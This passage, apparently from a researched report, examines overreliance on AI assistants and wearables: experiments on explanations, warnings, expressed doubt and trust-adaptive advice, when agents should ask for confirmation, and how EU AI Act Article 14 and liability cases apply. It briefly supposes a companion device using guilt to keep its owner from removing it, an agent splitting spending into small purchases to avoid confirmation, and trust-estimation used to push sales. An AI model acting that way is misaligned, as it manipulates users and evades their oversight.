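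Which group does best depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, the explanation group would have been right about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the whole-article group and 84% for the paragraph group. People might behave differently with a better AI, but this calculation suggests that encouraging doubt about a very accurate assistant can do more harm than good, unless the rare errors are serious.

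Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, so its explanations weren't a fair second opinion either. It sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. An AI instructed to look for faults might have helped people more.

Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make answers easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations had this effect only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This fits the model in which people check less when checking takes more effort.

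A voice assistant could read out a source. Three paragraphs might take a minute or more, but one line from the recipe would take a few seconds. Irons and colleagues' results suggest that one line would work for a simple fact such as a quantity, where the kind of support made no difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people did better with the whole article than with the AI's explanation, but few people would want to listen to a whole article through an earpiece while cooking.

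### Warnings and admissions of doubt

A general warning is easy to add but seems to do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the words "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. The word "Verify" did no better in Skitka's flight simulator.

More specific warnings look more promising. In another experiment in the review, people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. VisionClaw's glasses, for example, had trouble reading the small print on receipts. An assistant with that weakness could say "I often misread small print" when its owner photographs a receipt, but not when she asks for the time in Tokyo.

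An assistant can also express doubt about a particular answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarises research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. Expressing doubt this way suits a device without a screen because it takes only a few words.

The value of an assistant's expressed doubt depends on how well it matches the assistant's errors. Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers, 8 of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 10. If those 10 include 6 of the wrong ones, a wearer who checks only the doubtful answers finds most of the errors with 10 checks. If the assistant expresses doubt at random, she finds about one. If it hedges every answer, she learns no more than she would from a general warning.

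### Interrupting only when trust is too high or too low

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an assistant that changed its behaviour according to how much the user trusted it. Lay people each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

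The more people said they trusted the AI, the more often they switched to its answer on the next problem when their own first answer differed, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 in three versions of the experiment. People with higher trust also accepted wrong advice more often (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and rejected right advice less often (-0.74 to -0.90). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

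These correlations use averages of the decisions made at each level of trust, which smooths out differences between people and problems, so trust would predict any single decision much less well.

In the adaptive version, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer when trust was 4 or lower. When trust was 9 or 10, it gave a reason it might be wrong, such as another illness that would fit the symptoms. Most of the tests used a simulated AI, but one used a real language model, with 30 people in each group.

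| When the person and the AI first disagreed | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right advice rejected, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final answers correct, at high or low trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Everyone in the experiment answered before seeing the simulated AI's advice, but with only that safeguard, people still accepted more than half of the wrong advice when they trusted the AI most. Showing them reasons against the AI's answer also helped, though generally less when the AI gave reasons every time. In one version, people who always saw the reasons did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them.

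Making people wait ten seconds before their final choice also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking made no useful difference when trust was low.

An earpiece could easily add "but it could also be the other platform", but deciding when to add it is harder. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to rate their trust after every problem, which few wearers would tolerate. They also tried five ways of estimating trust from people's past interactions, but none reliably identified when trust was high or low. Even those methods needed a record of whether each earlier answer was right, which a worn device seldom has.

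Users' high trust may also be deserved, in which case the added doubts would waste their time or lead them away from right answers. A company could use the technique to sell things, for instance by adding a persuasive explanation whenever a customer seems doubtful about a purchase. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using it to manipulate people and suggest telling users that the assistant is estimating their trust.

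### An assistant that comes off after the task

A simpler way to limit deference is to wear the assistant less. *The Pen* describes a pen-shaped device that sits behind the ear. It has a microphone, a camera and a speaker, and locally processes what it captures. The user puts it on for a task and returns it to a pocket afterwards. Pressing it once takes a photo, holding it down lets the user ask a question, and a vibration shows what the device is doing.

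Six people aged 18 to 53 tried the device for 12 to 30 minutes while studying or working at a whiteboard. They didn't always feel that a session had begun when they put it on. One felt it had started only after pressing the device, so the designers concluded that a clear start also needs a deliberate action and a signal from the device in response. Several people liked using it only at selected moments. But photos sometimes took repeated attempts, which interrupted their work. They also felt uncomfortable using it around others, who might overhear them or notice the camera.

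The study included no deliberately wrong answers, so it can't show whether people checked more. There are still reasons to expect some benefit. A cook can't mistake silence for approval if the assistant is in her pocket, and having to fetch it may prompt her to try to work out the answer herself. Once she puts it behind her ear, though, its spoken answers are as hard to check as any other earpiece's.

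The design also prevents the assistant from pointing out a mistake its owner hasn't noticed. Some of the six wanted more proactive help, even though they liked being in control.

### The check that people switch off

People are likely to get annoyed by a check that interrupts them and switch it off, but a check that never interrupts them may not change what they do. The nutrition experiment illustrates the first problem, and the failed ChatGPT warning illustrates the second. The claim that people would switch off an annoying check is partly a guess, because these experiments measured how much people disliked a check, not whether they would have turned it off at home.

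A rough calculation shows why users might turn off a feature that makes them pause before accepting an answer. Suppose a woman asks her earpiece 20 questions a day and gets one wrong answer. The earpiece makes her wait ten seconds before she can accept each answer, which lowers her chance of accepting a wrong one from 50% to 40%. Over ten days, she avoids one mistake and spends 33 minutes waiting. If most of her questions are about the weather and song titles, she would be right to turn the pause off.

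She could keep the wait only for the two important questions she asks each day, such as the dose of a medicine. If those answers are wrong as often as the others, she still waits 33 minutes for each mistake she avoids, spread over 100 days. But she waits only 20 seconds a day, and the mistakes she avoids are the ones that matter.

Another option is to have people check advice later, when they are less busy. Welzel and Vincent built a writing program that shows people how closely their text matches an AI's suggestions. In a test with four students, it seemed to make them more aware of what they had borrowed. A wearable's phone app could similarly list the advice its owner followed that day, with sources. She would see the list too late to fix the cake, but she could still correct a calendar entry for Friday. Greater awareness among four students is weak evidence that such a list would work,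 and she might never open it.

### Which actions need a yes?

The same trade-off applies when an assistant carries out tasks. If VisionClaw had asked permission for every action, each researcher who wore it would have had to answer about 32 times a day, often just to let it open a web page.

No experiment seems to compare confirming every action on a wearable device with confirming only costly or irreversible ones, but a hypothetical example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions over ten months, 500 of them costly or hard to undo, and gets 4% of each kind wrong. If the agent asks about every action, its owner gets used to saying yes and notices only a fifth of the mistakes. If it asks only about the costly actions, she listens carefully and notices four-fifths of the mistakes among them.

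| | Confirm everything | Confirm only costly actions |
|---|---|---|
| Times she has to answer | 10,000 | 500 |
| Costly mistakes caught (of 20) | 4 | 16 |
| Minor mistakes caught (of 380) | 76 | 0 |

If she listened equally carefully under both rules, having her confirm everything would catch just as many costly mistakes and most of the minor ones too. The argument for asking less therefore depends on how quickly her attention fades. Research on complacency suggests that it would fade, because nearly every request she checked would be fine.

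If users are to confirm only high-stakes actions, the system needs a way to identify them. Leaving this to the model would be risky, because a model that misinterprets a request may also misjudge how much it matters. A fixed list would be safer, and could include payments, messages to other people, deletions, unlocking doors and perhaps new entries in the memory profile. The list would also need a limit on total spending, or the agent could make thirty $3 purchases without confirmation. For other actions, an easy way to undo them could replace confirmation.

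The wording of the request also affects what people can check. If the agent asks the woman with the water filter "Two packs of the large filter for $38?" instead of "Shall I order it?", she can check the quantity, size and price. The agent could go further and borrow from cognitive forcing by asking how many packs she wants before it reads out the order. For a large payment, a picture of the item on her phone would be a better check than anything she could hear.

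### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it with a button or something similar. The company must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

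General warnings do little to change what people do, so making users aware of automation bias is a modest goal. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a manual could explain automation bias clearly, but the product might still give advice to someone who is holding a pan of hot oil and can't easily check it.

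Article 14 has one strict rule, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. An organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If this rule covered the shopkeeper's face-recognition glasses, he couldn't follow a customer round the shop just because the glasses showed a thief's name beside her face.

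The EU's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

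Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) explains that an AI system in the product group is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a regulated product, or be such a product itself, and it must require assessment by an outside body before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the postponement, also narrowed the first condition so that AI meant solely for user assistance or convenience doesn't count as a safety component. Most of what consumer glasses and wristbands do fits that description.

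| Device | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Glasses that translate menus and answer questions | Probably not high-risk |
| A wristband that an employer uses to assess staff | Probably high-risk, from December 2027 |
| A pendant that reads its owner's emotions from her voice | Probably high-risk, from December 2027 |
| A fall detector sold as a medical device | High-risk if an outside body must assess it, from August 2028 |
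| A robotic pet sold as a toy | High-risk if an outside body must assess it, from August 2028 |

The boundary could still change. The Commission published draft guidelines on it in May 2026, and the final version is due by the end of the year. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that the draft interprets the outside-assessment condition broadly, so it may cover more products than companies had assumed.

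For the listed uses, classification depends on the maker's intended purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. Human involvement doesn't change it, so the employer's wristband would stay high-risk even if a manager reviewed every assessment. But a general assistant probably wouldn't become high-risk just because some owners used it to choose between job applicants.

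Even if Article 14 covered ordinary glasses, it would fit them poorly. It refers to people "to whom human oversight is assigned", which makes sense in a hospital that can train its staff and give them time to check, but nobody assigns consumers to oversee their own devices.

### Making companies answer for wrong answers

Some other rules do apply to consumer devices, though they target deception more than overreliance. The AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban might cover a wearable companion that used guilt to stop its lonely owner from taking it off, if the harm was serious enough. It wouldn't cover ordinary errors, such as a wrong answer about baking powder.

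The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. Blanchard and colleagues cite its case against DoNotPay, which had to pay $193,000 after it claimed without evidence in its marketing that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. Such cases may help people check more, because advertising an assistant as reliable can undo the effect of its disclaimer.

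Liability instead makes a company pay when a customer believes its wrong answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website's chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. The decision gives companies a reason to make their answers right, which helps even customers who never check, but it doesn't encourage customers to check.

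Responsibility would be less clear if the assistant in a traveller's glasses gave her the wrong refund rule. The airline didn't provide the assistant, and the maker of the glasses doesn't speak for the airline. She would also have to prove what she heard, which could be difficult if the device kept no record of the answer.
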